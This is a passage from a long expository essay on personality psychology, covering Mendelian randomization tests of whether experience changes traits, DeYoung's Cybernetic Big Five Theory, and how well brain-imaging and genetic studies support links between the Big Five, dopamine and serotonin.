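Correlations from a single questionnaire session rarely distinguish these accounts, since a network and a latent variable can produce very similar correlations. Changing one part of the supposed network would be more informative. If a shy man started going to parties every week, the network account implies that he should gradually become more talkative and at ease in other settings too, whereas Five-Factor Theory implies that he would acquire a habit but remain as introverted as before.

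### Outcomes that follow single items

Mõttus approaches the question by looking at the consequences of traits. He compares a trait, as realists understand it, to a generator inside the person. John's extraversion generator runs more slowly than Jane's, so he goes to fewer parties and talks less. If he also has fewer one-night stands, the slower generator may be the reason, rather than his avoidance of parties specifically. In that case, everything that reflects extraversion should be associated with the number of one-night stands, roughly in proportion to how strongly it reflects extraversion. If only one or two questionnaire items show the association, the cause is more likely to be whatever those items measure.

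The narrow parts of a trait predict many outcomes better than the whole trait does. Briley and Tucker-Drob describe a study in which trained raters chose five narrow traits that they expected to predict 40 kinds of behaviour. These five accounted for more of the variance in behaviour than the Big Five did. Narrow traits have also been better predictors of school achievement, drug use and length of life. A total score can be misleading. Impulsiveness is linked to body weight, for example, but some impulsiveness items are about eating too much of one's favourite foods.

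Asendorpf cites a 1959 study of psychiatric patients in which the best predictor of relapse was the thickness of the patient's file in inches. A thick file reflects long and complicated problems, so it predicts relapse well, but it does not show what the problems are or how to treat them. Asendorpf thinks conscientiousness predicts a long life in much the same way, by adding up many separate causes.

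Two replies to Mõttus weaken this argument. Baumert, Schmitt and Blum (2016), in *Beware of Indirect Effects*, point out that one trait can affect an outcome in opposite ways. Extraversion might make people sociable, which helps them find a partner, and also dominant, which strains the relationship. Sociability would then predict being married and dominance would predict being single, even though extraversion caused both. To test whether it did, researchers would need to define extraversion independently of the behaviour it is supposed to cause. Eysenck did this by attributing it to how strongly a system in the brainstem responds to stimulation, which an experimenter could in principle test by giving people a stimulant.

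Van Bork, Rhemtulla and Borsboom (2016), in *Composites Can Be Causal Too*, argue that a trait might have effects even if it were only a sum of its parts. The time it takes to find a seat on a train depends on the number of passengers. That number is the men plus the women, but once we know the total, knowing how many are women doesn't help us predict the time. The number of women does matter, however, for predicting the number of high heels on the train. Van Bork and colleagues suggest that obesity could similarly result from a high total of impulsive habits, whichever habits make up the total.

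Realists about traits can fall back on this view. Conscientiousness could belong to a person and help cause a long life without being a single inner quantity. But it would not be a basic tendency in McCrae and Costa's sense, because the person's habits would make up the trait rather than result from it.

### Testing whether experience changes traits

The preprint by Schwaba and colleagues also tests whether experience changes traits. It uses Mendelian randomization, which treats genetic variants as a natural experiment. Suppose a variant raises average education by 0.02 standard deviations and average openness by 0.004. If the variant affects openness only by keeping people in education, an extra standard deviation of education must raise openness by 0.004 ÷ 0.02, or 0.2 standard deviations. Researchers combine many such variants, and they can reverse the calculation to estimate the effect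 of openness on education.

This reasoning depends on three assumptions. The variants must be associated with the supposed cause. They must not be associated with anything else that affects the outcome, such as family background. And they must affect the outcome only through the supposed cause. The third assumption is the most doubtful, since most variants affect many things. Schwaba and colleagues therefore used three statistical methods that tolerate different violations of it. One method takes a weighted median of the estimates from separate variants, so a minority of misleading variants has little effect on the result. They counted an effect as plausible only if all three methods gave the same direction and at least two clearly excluded zero.

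They chose 13 outcomes that seemed most likely to satisfy the assumptions and found 33 plausible effects. In 24 of them, a trait affected an outcome. Conscientiousness reduced body mass index, the likelihood of starting to smoke and the number of hospital stays. Extraversion increased the risk of COVID infection, and neuroticism made healthy ageing less likely.

The other nine effects ran from outcomes to traits. Education, higher body mass index and starting to smoke each affected several traits. Five-Factor Theory denies such effects, at least when they come from ordinary experience. As a check, the researchers tested birthweight and numbers of brothers and sisters, which should be associated with a person's own personality only if family background distorts the results. They found no associations.

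McCrae and Costa could reply that smoking and body weight may alter the brain through nicotine or hormones, which postulate 1b allows. Education is a harder case because schooling does not easily count as a biological influence.

They could also question the direction of the effects. Some variants may make people conscientious, which keeps them in education. Others may make people adventurous, which leads them to try cigarettes. If enough of the variants for education or smoking work like this, an effect of personality will look like an effect on personality. Family background also affects the associations between variants and education much more than those for personality, as the comparisons within families showed. The evidence for the nine effects on traits is therefore weaker than the evidence for the 24 effects of traits, though the checks with birthweight and siblings give it some support.

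A third answer is that education changes only people's habits and self-descriptions. Mendelian randomization cannot rule this out, because it relies on the same questionnaires as other research.

The calculation behind the 24 effects of traits treats extraversion as one quantity, but people probably catch COVID because they spend time with others, not because they are assertive. If some variants affect sociability and others assertiveness, only those for sociability should raise the risk of infection, and the estimated effect of "extraversion" would be a mixture of the two. Comparing the variants' effects on infection would be worthwhile, because unequal effects would be further evidence against a single cause.

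Schwaba and colleagues themselves want confirmation from other natural experiments. For education, a rise in the school-leaving age would be suitable because it keeps some pupils in school for an extra year based on when they were born, not on their genes or personalities. Researchers could ask both the pupils and their friends whether the pupils later became more open or conscientious.

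## Cybernetic Big Five Theory: traits as settings of a goal-seeking system

McCrae and Costa attribute traits to biology without specifying the mechanisms. Colin DeYoung, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, has tried to describe them. He accepts that each of the Big Five has several causes, so his theory does not require a single inner quantity behind each trait, which twin researchers failed to find.

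Two older theories had linked traits to brain systems. Eysenck proposed in the 1960s that introverts' brains are more easily aroused than extraverts', so introverts need less stimulation and are more likely to avoid it. Jeffrey Gray distinguished a system for approaching rewards from systems for dealing with threats, and attributed personality differences to how sensitive these systems are.

DeYoung (2014), in *Cybernetic Big Five Theory*, includes versions of Gray's systems in a general account of how people pursue goals.

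### The control cycle

Cybernetics is the study of goal-directed systems that regulate themselves. A thermostat, for example, has a target temperature, senses the actual one and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. A goal in this sense is any state that guides what a system does, and many human goals are unconscious.

DeYoung divides the pursuit of a goal into five stages. One of his examples is a hungry person looking in the refrigerator, which would go like this:

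1. Goal activation: hunger makes finding food important enough to guide what the man does next.
2. Action selection: he decides to try the refrigerator.
3. Action: he walks to the kitchen and opens the door.
4. Outcome interpretation: he sees half a lemon and some old rice, and recognises that there is nothing he wants to eat.
5. Goal comparison: he has no dinner, so his current state does not match his goal.

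After a mismatch, the cycle usually starts again with the same goal. The man may now think of a restaurant or a grocery shop. If he had found a good meal, he would have moved on to another goal. If every shop were closed, he might give up and go to bed.

Most of the stages overlap. The man constantly interprets what he sees, and he may be planning the next step while he carries out the current one. DeYoung still presents the process as a cycle because people can rarely carry out more than one action at once, even though the brain does many other things in parallel.

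The cycle depends on mechanisms that must operate whatever the goal is, such as those that detect a mismatch. It also depends on what the man has learned, such as that restaurants sell food and where the nearest one is. DeYoung traces traits to differences in the general mechanisms and calls the lasting contents of memory "characteristic adaptations".

### How a setting produces a pattern

One thermostat may switch the heating on when a room is half a degree too cold, and another only when it is two degrees too cold. This tolerance is a parameter, a quantity that affects how a mechanism responds every time it operates. DeYoung proposes that people's control mechanisms also differ in their parameters, and that each person's parameters are fairly stable.

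His main example is sensitivity to reward, which he thinks underlies extraversion. A deliberately simple model shows how it could work. Suppose that a woman accepts an invitation if

s × r > c

where r is how rewarding the evening promises to be, from 0 to 10, s is her sensitivity to reward, and c is the effort of going out. Let all values of r be equally common and let c be 4. Ruth, whose sensitivity is 1, accepts any invitation that promises more than 4, which is 60 per cent of them. Nina's sensitivity is 0.5, so she accepts only those above 8, or 20 per cent.

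Nina may be at a party on an evening when Ruth stays at home, but over a year Ruth will go out three times as often. In a month without invitations, this difference between them wouldn't show. DeYoung makes both points about traits in general. He cites William Fleeson's studies, in which people reported how they were acting and feeling at many moments of the day. Everyone acted more extraverted at some times than at others, but each person's average was very stable from week to week.

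Different settings can also produce the same pattern. Suppose Clara is as sensitive to reward as Ruth but finds going out exhausting, so her c is 8. She will accept the same invitations as Nina. If longer journeys raised the effort by 1 for both, Nina would stop going out, while Clara would still accept one invitation in ten.

DeYoung allows for several causes by using what statisticians call a MIMIC model, short for "multiple indicators, multiple causes":

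L = γ₁P₁ + γ₂P₂ + … + u

xⱼ = λⱼL + sⱼ

Each P is a parameter of the reward mechanisms, and each γ is the size of that parameter's effect on L, the overall sensitivity to reward. The term u covers any other influences on L. The second equation comes from the common-pathway model, and each xⱼ is a facet of extraversion.

On their own, these two equations would fail the same twin tests as the common-pathway model, because the parameters affect the facets only through L. DeYoung avoids this problem by assuming that narrower traits also have their own causes. That assumption is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a defender can explain away a failed test by adding a cause at a lower level.

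### Two metatraits, five traits and ten aspects

DeYoung arranges traits in four levels. The top level consists of two "metatraits", stability and plasticity, which correspond to the two broad factors Digman found in 1997. The Big Five come next, followed by two aspects of each, and then many narrow facets. He renames openness to experience "openness/intellect", because each half of the name describes one of its aspects.

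| Metatrait | Big Five trait | Proposed function | Aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasticity | Extraversion | Pursuing specific rewards | Assertiveness, enthusiasm |
| Plasticity | Openness/intellect | Exploring information | Openness, intellect |
| Stability | Neuroticism (low) | When high, defending against uncertainty, threat and punishment | Volatility, withdrawal |
| Stability | Conscientiousness | Protecting long-term or abstract goals from disruption | Industriousness, orderliness |
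| Stability | Agreeableness | Coordinating one's goals with other people's | Compassion, politeness |

**Extraversion.** In this theory, a reward is anything that indicates progress towards a goal. DeYoung links assertiveness mainly to wanting a reward and enthusiasm mainly to enjoying it. The two overlap because reaching a small goal, such as passing an exam, is both enjoyable and a sign that a larger goal is closer. He thinks "introversion" is a misleading name for low extraversion, because people with low scores respond less to the rewards around them but are not necessarily absorbed in their own thoughts.

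**Neuroticism.** A mismatch may mean only that the person should try again, or it may be a sign of danger. DeYoung attributes neuroticism to the parameters that determine how readily a mismatch triggers a defensive response. Volatility reflects active defence, such as anger or panicked flight. Withdrawal reflects the tendency to hold back when motives conflict, as when a man wants to ask someone out but fears rejection. He will be anxious if he still thinks he has a chance, and he may become depressed if he comes to see the goal as unattainable.

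**Openness/intellect.** People high in this trait form more complex interpretations of the world. DeYoung links intellect to finding logical and causal patterns, and openness to noticing patterns in what one sees and hears. In a 2010 study, intellect but not openness predicted working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information in mind, while openness but not intellect predicted the unconscious learning of patterns. DeYoung counts intelligence as a facet of this trait, whereas McCrae and Costa treat it as a separate basic tendency.

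**Conscientiousness.** Of the trait's two aspects, industriousness means putting long-term goals first, and orderliness means following rules, including one's own. Industrious people tend to be less neurotic and orderly people more neurotic. DeYoung suggests that anxiety interrupts long-term work but can make rules attractive as a form of protection. Chimpanzees are the only other species in which he knows of a similar factor, so he thinks the mechanisms evolved fairly recently. He says psychologists may understand these mechanisms less well than those of any other trait.

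**Agreeableness.** A solitary animal could complete the control cycle without considering others, but humans depend on one another, and DeYoung thinks they have evolved separate mechanisms for cooperation. Compassion reflects fairly automatic concern for others, while politeness involves more deliberate restraint of aggression.

This offers a reason why there are five broad traits, which McCrae and Costa's theory does not. Four of the functions are useful for pursuing almost any goal, and the fifth is necessary for living in groups. But DeYoung worked out the functions after other researchers had found the factors, so the fit between them is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. An earlier theory by Lawrence Van Egeren linked each trait to one of the five stages, but DeYoung rejects this because most of the mechanisms affect several stages. He also has no explanation for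 why each trait should have exactly two aspects.

### Stability, plasticity and brain chemistry

DeYoung, Peterson and Higgins (2002) found Digman's two factors again in 245 students and 222 other adults, and gave them their present names, Stability and Plasticity. The names come from a problem that the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg described. A learning system must protect what it already knows but also be able to change when its surroundings do.

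In DeYoung's theory, stability is the ability to keep pursuing a goal despite impulses and distractions, and plasticity is the tendency to explore by creating new goals, interpretations and strategies. The opposite of plasticity is rigidity, not stability, so a person can be high or low in both. In a study of how often people did 400 specific things, stability was associated almost entirely with doing certain things less often, such as losing one's temper or going without sleep, and plasticity almost entirely with doing certain things more often, such as telling jokes or attending public lectures.

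Both metatraits concern how people deal with uncertainty, which DeYoung describes using entropy, a measure from information theory. If someone has n equally plausible answers to "what is happening?" or "what should I do?", the entropy is log₂ n bits. Two equally plausible explanations for a friend's silence give 1 bit, and eight give 3 bits. When a man loses his job, his entropy rises sharply because many of his plans and beliefs depended on it. High stability helps him avoid being overwhelmed while high plasticity helps him find a new direction.

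Critics doubt that the metatraits exist. Replication Index's *No Evidence for A Higher-Oder Plasticity Factor* (2020) disputes plasticity, and another post on the same psychology blog argues that both metatraits may result from questionnaire items that measure more than one trait. If some questions about agreeableness also measure a second trait, scores on the two traits will correlate even if the traits themselves do not. In *Are the metatraits fact or artifact?* (2026), DeYoung, Tai and colleagues tested such explanations using pooled results from earlier studies and new American and Croatian samples. Pham's University of Minnesota news item, *Stability and Plasticity*, reports that both metatraits survived these tests, which included ratings by peers. That supports the metatraits as real patterns in how people differ, though these patterns could have many causes.

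DeYoung hypothesizes that serotonin supports stability and dopamine supports plasticity. The DeYoung Personality Lab's *A Psychobiological Framework for Personality Psychology* also presents both links as hypotheses. Serotonin is supposed to help restrain disruptive impulses of every kind, including anger, fear and the pull of an immediate reward.

DeYoung's dopamine hypothesis is more detailed. *The neuromodulator of exploration* argues that all of dopamine's functions promote exploration. His reason is partly evolutionary. Anything that changes how much dopamine the brain makes will affect the whole dopamine system, so it would be awkward if its parts served conflicting purposes.

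He then assigns different roles to two groups of dopamine neurons:

- Value-coding neurons respond to how good or bad something is. They encourage people to pursue specific rewards, and DeYoung links them mainly to extraversion.
- Salience-coding neurons respond to anything important, whether good or bad. They encourage people to seek information, and DeYoung links them mainly to openness/intellect.

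The overall level of dopamine affects both groups and therefore plasticity, which would explain why extraversion and openness/intellect tend to go together. People seem to treat information as a reward. In one experiment, participants gave up limited resources to learn the answers to trivia questions.

An unexpected event is both a possible threat and a possible opportunity. DeYoung proposes that dopamine encourages people to explore it, while another neurotransmitter, noradrenaline, makes them stop and become wary. The balance between them affects what a person does. He also suggests that assertiveness depends more on dopamine, and enthusiasm more on the brain's own opiates.

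Unlike Cloninger, DeYoung does not match each trait to one neurotransmitter. The editorial *Dopaminergic foundations of personality and individual differences* also warns that dopamine does not correspond to any single trait.

### What DeYoung means by a trait

DeYoung defines traits as "probabilistic descriptions" of fairly lasting patterns in what people feel, want, think and do when they meet certain kinds of stimuli. He includes only kinds that human cultures have contained throughout evolution, such as rewards, threats and other people.

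By this definition, extraversion is a pattern that includes talking a lot, feeling cheerful and seeking company, rather than a hidden property such as sensitivity to reward. The settings of the control system cause that pattern. In the simple model above, Ruth's extraversion is her tendency to go out often, and her value of s is one of its causes.

DeYoung's wording varies a little. He also calls traits the patterns themselves, and *Integrating Cybernetic Big Five Theory with the free energy principle* (2021), which he wrote with Adam Safron, calls them "manifestations" of variation in the parameters. The difference matters when he says that traits affect people's health and careers. He attributes these effects to patterns of behaviour, which can make people ill in a way that a description cannot.

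McCrae and Costa, by contrast, treat the trait as the hidden cause. If researchers found that extraverted people have no single inner cause in common, McCrae and Costa would have to conclude that extraversion, as they understand it, does not exist. On DeYoung's definition it would still exist, and at most his explanation of it would need to change.

Buss and Craik count what a person has done, whereas DeYoung also includes how the person tends to respond to certain kinds of situation. He quotes the psychologist Auke Tellegen's description of a trait as a "disposition to exhibit reaction R under condition S". Ruth's pattern therefore includes how she would tend to respond to invitations she hasn't yet received.

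DeYoung recognises a second meaning of "trait", the typical level at which the underlying processes work, and thinks this is often what people mean in conversation. The two meanings give different readings of "he will go to the party because he is extraverted". In DeYoung's main sense, the speaker infers one act from a general pattern. The inference is not merely circular, because the speaker could make it without knowing whether the man had ever been to a party. In the second sense, the speaker claims that some mechanism associated with extraversion will help cause him to go.

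DeYoung considers the second usage convenient but risky, because psychologists know much more about the patterns than about their causes. People answer a questionnaire by reporting how they usually act and feel, so he warns against treating the score as a measure of any particular underlying process. Nina and Clara would get the same score on a questionnaire about going out, though their settings differ.

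His main definition does not mention mechanisms, but it is not completely neutral about them. He limits traits to responses to long-standing stimuli, reasoning that people will have evolved mechanisms for dealing with these.

### How traits and adaptations affect each other

DeYoung defines characteristic adaptations as "relatively stable goals, interpretations, and strategies" that relate to a person's particular circumstances. He distinguishes them from traits by asking whether the pattern is a response to something found in every culture. Being argumentative is a trait because people everywhere have disagreements, while being a trial lawyer is an adaptation because it depends on a particular legal system. A general habit of avoiding problems is also a trait, but avoiding one particular acquaintance is an adaptation.

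The rule splits some familiar concepts into traits and adaptations. Self-esteem is a trait in this theory because people in all cultures judge themselves as good or bad. A woman's story about her own life is an adaptation, and so is her belief that she falls short of a local standard of beauty. That belief may lower her self-esteem, in which case an adaptation has changed a trait.

DeYoung argues that traits and goals can influence each other, which Five-Factor Theory does not allow. He imagines someone low in conscientiousness who decides that a career matters more than a favourite pleasure. At first only the goal changes, but the mechanisms that keep this person working now have less temptation to overcome. As those mechanisms become more effective, the person may become more conscientious in general. Health, jobs and relationships can also change traits, either by altering the settings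 directly or by changing the surroundings that shape them.

DeYoung calls McCrae and Costa's position incoherent because they accept that psychotherapy can change traits but not that other experiences can. His theory is consistent with the higher openness of Chinese students born in Canada, and with an effect of education on personality. It would also have been consistent with the opposite results, since he does not specify how much an experience should change a trait.

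His distinction between mechanisms and settings solves a problem with McCrae and Costa's argument from a shared genome. Everyone can have the same mechanisms while genes and experience give each person different settings. The shared mechanisms would explain why similar traits appear across cultures. The distinction may also explain why genetic and environmental effects form similar factors. If both act on the same mechanisms, both should tend to change the same groups of feelings and habits.

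DeYoung does not rule out networks either. Anxiety may disturb sleep, which causes fatigue and then depression, so some parts of neuroticism may sustain each other. But he doubts that many narrow links of this kind would produce the same five groups of traits in different cultures. He thinks the groups must come mainly from systems with broad effects. Serotonin, for example, affects sleep, appetite and mood at once.

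### How precise the theory is

*Connections to, Implications of, and Directions for a Cybernetic Theory of Psychopathology* (Hopwood and Schwaba, 2018) is a sympathetic critique of DeYoung and Robert Krueger's version of the theory, which defines mental disorder as a persistent failure to move towards one's goals because one cannot find new goals, interpretations or strategies when the old ones fail. Hopwood and Schwaba call the framework "highly generative albeit abstract" and ask how researchers can reliably distinguish traits from adaptations, or measure goals. They also note that there is much more theory than evidence about whether changes in adaptations lead to changes in traits.

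Measuring traits separately from adaptations is a serious difficulty. DeYoung points out that a question about whether someone enjoys meeting people in bars measures an adaptation, since not every culture has bars. He argues that a total score can still measure a trait if all the adaptations in the questionnaire mainly reflect that trait. But if someone's score rises after a move to a new city, it is hard to know whether the trait has changed or only several adaptations. McCrae and Costa face much the same problem with basic tendencies.

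Heritability does not help distinguish traits from adaptations. DeYoung claims that genes affect adaptations only through traits, so one might expect adaptations to be less heritable than traits. But he adds that it may be extremely difficult to identify and measure all the traits that contribute to an adaptation. If researchers found genetic effects on an adaptation that known traits did not explain, they could therefore always suppose that they had missed a trait.

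The theory can also be too flexible about behaviour. In a study of managers at work, each manager tended to feel more neurotic when acting more conscientiously, but the more conscientious managers were less neurotic on average. DeYoung suggests that pursuing a goal makes threats to it more noticeable at the time, while conscientious work prevents trouble in the long run. This explanation is sensible, though he admits it is speculative. But if conscientiousness can either raise or lower neuroticism, the theory needs to predict when each will happen.

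Some of the theory's predictions are more specific, so an experiment could more easily contradict them. DeYoung predicts that, just after completing one step of a larger task, more enthusiastic people will be less motivated to continue and more assertive people will be more motivated. He reasons that people who especially enjoy reaching a goal may relax for a while afterwards, whereas people with a strong drive should carry on.

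A computer model would force the theory's supporters to be more exact. DeYoung praises one by Stephen Read and colleagues, in which extraversion, neuroticism and a third trait similar to conscientiousness are parameters of an artificial system. Safron and DeYoung look instead to the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how living things keep themselves in the limited range of states in which they can survive. Its central quantity is

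F = −ln p(o) + D

Here o is what the organism senses, and p(o) is how probable its internal model makes that observation. The first term measures surprise, which is larger when the observation is less probable. D, which is never negative, measures how far the organism's beliefs about the causes of o are from the best beliefs its model allows. The organism can reduce F by improving its beliefs, or by acting so that it senses what it expects. Goals count as a kind of expectation here, so a hungry man "expects" to be fed and looks for food until he is.

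In the active inference framework, an organism chooses actions partly for the outcomes it prefers and partly for what it will learn. *Embodied Cognition and the Structure of Personality* notes that stability and plasticity are central to Safron and DeYoung's synthesis. A modeller could, for instance, represent higher plasticity as a greater weight on learning. Safron and DeYoung describe the framework only as potentially valuable for modelling personality. Safron and Sheikhbahaee (2023) continued the project in *Towards Understanding Persons and Their Personalities with Cybernetic Big 5 Theory*.

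PsyPost's *The new enactivist big five theory of personality could provide unique insights* (2023) describes a less mathematical version of the theory by Garri Hovhannisyan and John Vervaeke. They keep DeYoung's five dimensions but emphasise how people make sense of the world by taking part in it, without wanting to reduce this experience to mechanisms.

Equations alone will not make the theory testable, because a modeller who can choose a person's preferences freely can fit almost any behaviour. Researchers could test it better by estimating someone's settings from one task, such as a gambling game, and using them to predict the person's behaviour in a quite different one. They could also check whether the same settings predict how friends describe that person's personality.

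## How well the brain evidence supports these accounts

Cybernetic Big Five Theory makes predictions about the brain as well as behaviour. If extraverts are more sensitive to reward, for instance, they should differ from introverts in the parts of the brain that process rewards. McCrae and Costa's theory is harder to test this way because it includes no claims about which parts of the brain matter. Much of the early research used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) to compare the sizes of brain regions.

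### Brain size and the Big Five

DeYoung, Hirsh and colleagues (2010), in *Testing predictions from personality neuroscience*, scanned 116 healthy adults who had also completed a Big Five questionnaire. They had worked out beforehand which regions should matter for each trait, and they adjusted for age, sex and the size of the whole brain. The results supported their predictions for four of the five traits:

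- Extraversion went with the volume of the medial orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that helps to process rewards.
- Neuroticism went with the volume of regions associated with threat, punishment and unpleasant emotion.
- Agreeableness went with the volume of regions that process information about other people's intentions.
- Conscientiousness went with the volume of the lateral prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and self-control.

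Predicting the regions in advance is better than searching the brain and explaining the results afterwards. But most regions have several functions, so researchers have some freedom to decide which regions suit a trait.

Avinun, Israel and colleagues (2020) studied almost ten times as many people, 1,107 university students, in *Little evidence for associations between the Big Five personality traits and variability*. They measured the thickness and surface area of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), the volume of deeper structures, and the condition of the white matter that connects different regions. They tried to reproduce an earlier study's findings and then searched the whole brain. The only association they found was weak, and it linked lower conscientiousness to a larger surface area in part of the temporal lobe. They advised caution even about this result because earlier studies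 did not support it.

The findings on conscientiousness, for example, agree poorly. *Widespread associations between trait conscientiousness and thickness of brain cortical regions* examined 578 older people in Scotland and found that the more conscientious ones had a thicker cortex in several places. It found no links with the cortex's surface area or with the volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cells. One study has linked conscientiousness to volume in one region, another to surface area in a second, and this one to thickness in several others. The participants' ages might explain some of the disagreement, since the cortex thins with age and may thin faster in some people than in others.

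Chen and Canli (2022), in *Nothing to see here*, reviewed the research on personality and brain structure published up to March 2020. They found 70 studies of grey matter volume, 20 of cortical thickness and 9 of surface area. Neuroticism was the most studied trait, but 30 studies found no association between it and the volume of any region they examined, and only 19 found one. A few results recurred, such as neurotic people having a smaller orbitofrontal cortex or a larger left amygdala, a structure involved in fear. Findings conflicted on whether neurotic people had more or less volume in parts of the temporal lobe and cerebellum.

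Even the agreements between studies are weaker than they look, because some came from studies that used overlapping groups of people from the Human Connectome Project, an American imaging study whose data are available to other researchers. Two papers that report the same finding in many of the same people do not amount to a replication. *Cortical morphometry of the five-factor model of personality* is one of several papers based on that project.

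Chen and Canli then combined the volume studies statistically, using the locations and strengths of the associations that each study had reported. They found no replicable result for any of the five traits. They suggest many possible reasons, including differences in the participants, questionnaires, scanners and statistical methods. Their method also has to estimate the results at brain locations where a study reported nothing, so it could miss weak effects, but it should have been able to find large ones if they existed.

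### Why small scanning studies mislead

A study of 116 people can produce a convincing correlation even when the true one is tiny. Suppose the true correlation between extraversion and the volume of some brain region is .05. With 116 people, a correlation must be at least about .18 in either direction to be significant at the conventional cutoff of p < .05. The study therefore has only about an 8 per cent chance of finding a significant result, and any significant estimate will be more than three times the size of the true correlation. About one in thirteen significant results would also have the wrong sign, suggesting that the region is smaller in extraverts when it is slightly larger.

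Brain scans make this worse because they allow thousands of comparisons. As in genome-wide studies, researchers use a stricter cutoff, but only the most exaggerated estimates pass it. At p < .001, the same study could report only correlations of .30 or more. A correlation of .30 would account for 9 per cent of the variance, compared with 0.25 per cent for the true correlation of .05. If journals then prefer positive findings, readers will see apparently strong associations that nobody can reproduce.

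In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) tested how often correlations between brain measures and psychological ones repeat in samples of different sizes. They drew the samples from scans of about 50,000 people in three large projects. Half of the correlations were weaker than about .01, and only the top 1 per cent exceeded .06. The largest that held up in a separate sample was .16. Results became reasonably reproducible only when samples reached the thousands.

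Most of the psychological measures in that work were of cognitive ability and mental health, so the exact figures may not apply to the Big Five. However, there is little reason to expect stronger associations with personality. Marek and colleagues found weaker associations with mental health questionnaires than with cognitive tests, and researchers usually measure the Big Five with questionnaires.

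The same arithmetic limits what the large null studies show. With 1,107 people, a single comparison at p < .05 has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about .08, and the correlation would have to be larger after correcting for many comparisons. Avinun and colleagues could therefore have missed many correlations of .05, and they accept that very small associations may exist, but their results count heavily against correlations of .30.

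### Whether fewer people could be enough

DeYoung, Hilger and colleagues (2025) responded in *Beyond increasing sample sizes*. They agree that studies of individual differences usually need at least hundreds of people, many more than most early studies had. But they argue that thousands aren't always necessary, because the number needed depends on the size of the effect, which researchers can often increase. They recommend choosing scanner tasks that suit the trait, measuring both the brain and the trait more reliably, tailoring brain measures to each person, and combining many brain measures into one prediction.

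Their point about reliability is easy to illustrate. Random error weakens an observed correlation according to the formula

observed r = true r × √(reliability of brain measure × reliability of questionnaire)

Suppose that extraversion and the brain's response to a reward truly correlate at .20, and that the extraversion questionnaire has a reliability of .80 but the brain measure only .40. The observed correlation will be about .11, and a study will need roughly 610 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at p < .05. If longer scans raise the reliability of the brain measure to .80, the observed correlation will be .16, and the study will need about 300 people for the same chance.

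The choice of task also matters because DeYoung's theory predicts that the brains of extraverts and introverts will differ when there is something to gain, but not necessarily at rest. A scan during a gambling game is therefore a fairer test of the theory than a measurement of brain volume.

Brain measures can be combined in the same way that a polygenic index combines genetic variants. If 20 unrelated brain measures each correlate with a trait at .05, their best combination will correlate with it at √(20 × .0025), or about .22. Researchers could detect that in a new group of about 155 people. But they would first need to estimate how much weight to give each measure, using a separate and perhaps far larger group.

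This is a good reply to the claim that every study needs thousands of participants, but it doesn't vindicate the older findings, because most came from small studies that examined one region at a time. *The association between local brain structure and disgust propensity* cites a recommendation of more than 300 participants for reliably linking psychological characteristics to brain structure, far more than the 2010 study had.

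### Activity and connections

Brain function may be more closely related to personality than brain size. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which rises and falls with nerve cell activity. Two regions have high functional connectivity if their activity tends to rise and fall together. *Personality network neuroscience* (2021) considers how far networks of such regions could provide a unifying account of differences between people.

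Studies of connectivity have reached conflicting conclusions. *Personality reflection in the brain's intrinsic functional architecture remains elusive* (2020) looked for signs of the Big Five in the brain's activity at rest and concluded that they remain elusive. In the same year, *Robust prediction of individual personality from brain functional connectome* used resting scans of 810 young adults from the Human Connectome Project. The researchers selected the connections that correlated with a trait in one group of people, added them up and used the total to predict the trait in others. This worked for every trait except extraversion, but some of the predictions were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for age, sex, intelligence and head movement.

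Head movement is a particular problem because it changes the measured connections. If careless people fidget more in the scanner, a computer may be predicting low conscientiousness from the fidgeting rather than from brain connections. Extraversion was the one trait the method failed to predict, which is awkward for DeYoung's theory because his account of extraversion is among the most detailed. He could reply that people resting in a scanner have no reward to pursue.

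More recent work uses films, stories and similar material. *Deviation From Typical Brain Activity During Naturalistic Stimulation Is Related to Personality Traits* (2025) compares each person's brain activity with the group's typical pattern and relates the difference to personality. This approach could detect unusual ways of following a scene that a resting scan would miss. But a person's activity might be unusual because they are bored, have noticed different details or find the story upsetting. The measure alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, so it is far from identifying a setting such as sensitivity to reward.

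Better prediction would not solve this problem either. A model that adds up hundreds of connections may predict a questionnaire score without showing which connections matter or why, much as 300 questionnaire items predicted people's ages without explaining them.

Drug experiments come closer to testing a mechanism because the researcher changes something in the brain. *The relationship between personality traits and Alzheimer's disease*, a 2026 review, lists evidence that a drug blocking one type of dopamine receptor has effects that depend on people's "agentic" extraversion, which is close to what DeYoung calls assertiveness. This fits his hypothesis that dopamine makes people want rewards. But differences in how people respond to a drug are harder to detect than the drug's average effect, so these experiments also need large samples.

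### Do genes for dopamine and serotonin stand out?

DeYoung links extraversion and openness to dopamine, and the other three traits to serotonin. The genome-wide study of up to 1.14 million people, a 2025 preprint by Schwaba and colleagues, provides a separate test of these hypotheses. It examined whether the genetic variants associated with each trait were concentrated in or near genes especially active in dopamine or serotonin neurons.

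A test of this kind first gives every gene a score, z, for how strongly the variants in and around it are associated with the trait. It then fits an equation such as

z = b₀ + b₁S + controls + e

where S is 1 if the gene belongs to the set for one type of neuron, and 0 if it doesn't. If b₁ is above zero, genes in that set have stronger associations than other genes, and geneticists call the set "enriched". Repeating the test for many types of neuron shows which ones stand out. Schwaba and colleagues took their sets from studies of gene activity in mice and in human brains after death.

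Some sets for dopamine and serotonin neurons showed weak enrichment for particular traits, but these neurons were never among the most enriched types. Schwaba and colleagues conclude that theories of personality give them too much prominence. In Smithsonian magazine's *Part of Your Personality Is Encoded in Your Genes* (2026), the Princeton sociologist Dalton Conley, who did not take part in the research, says he thinks the findings cast doubt on the theory that serotonin drives neuroticism, but he would not reject it outright.

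Conley's caution is reasonable. The result makes it unlikely that common variants affect extraversion mainly through the cells that make dopamine. But dopamine acts on other cells that have receptors for it. A variant that made those cells more responsive could affect sensitivity to reward without appearing in the set for dopamine neurons. Life experience, or rare variants the study did not measure, could also alter how someone's dopamine system works. Schwaba and colleagues also tested each trait separately, whereas DeYoung expects dopamine to matter most for what extraversion and openness have in common.

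The test still weakens the case for the hypotheses. The early result on the serotonin transporter gene had already failed to replicate, and a study more than a thousand times as large has now found nothing special about serotonin neurons. The 2026 review of personality and Alzheimer's disease still lists the transporter gene in its table of findings on neuroticism.

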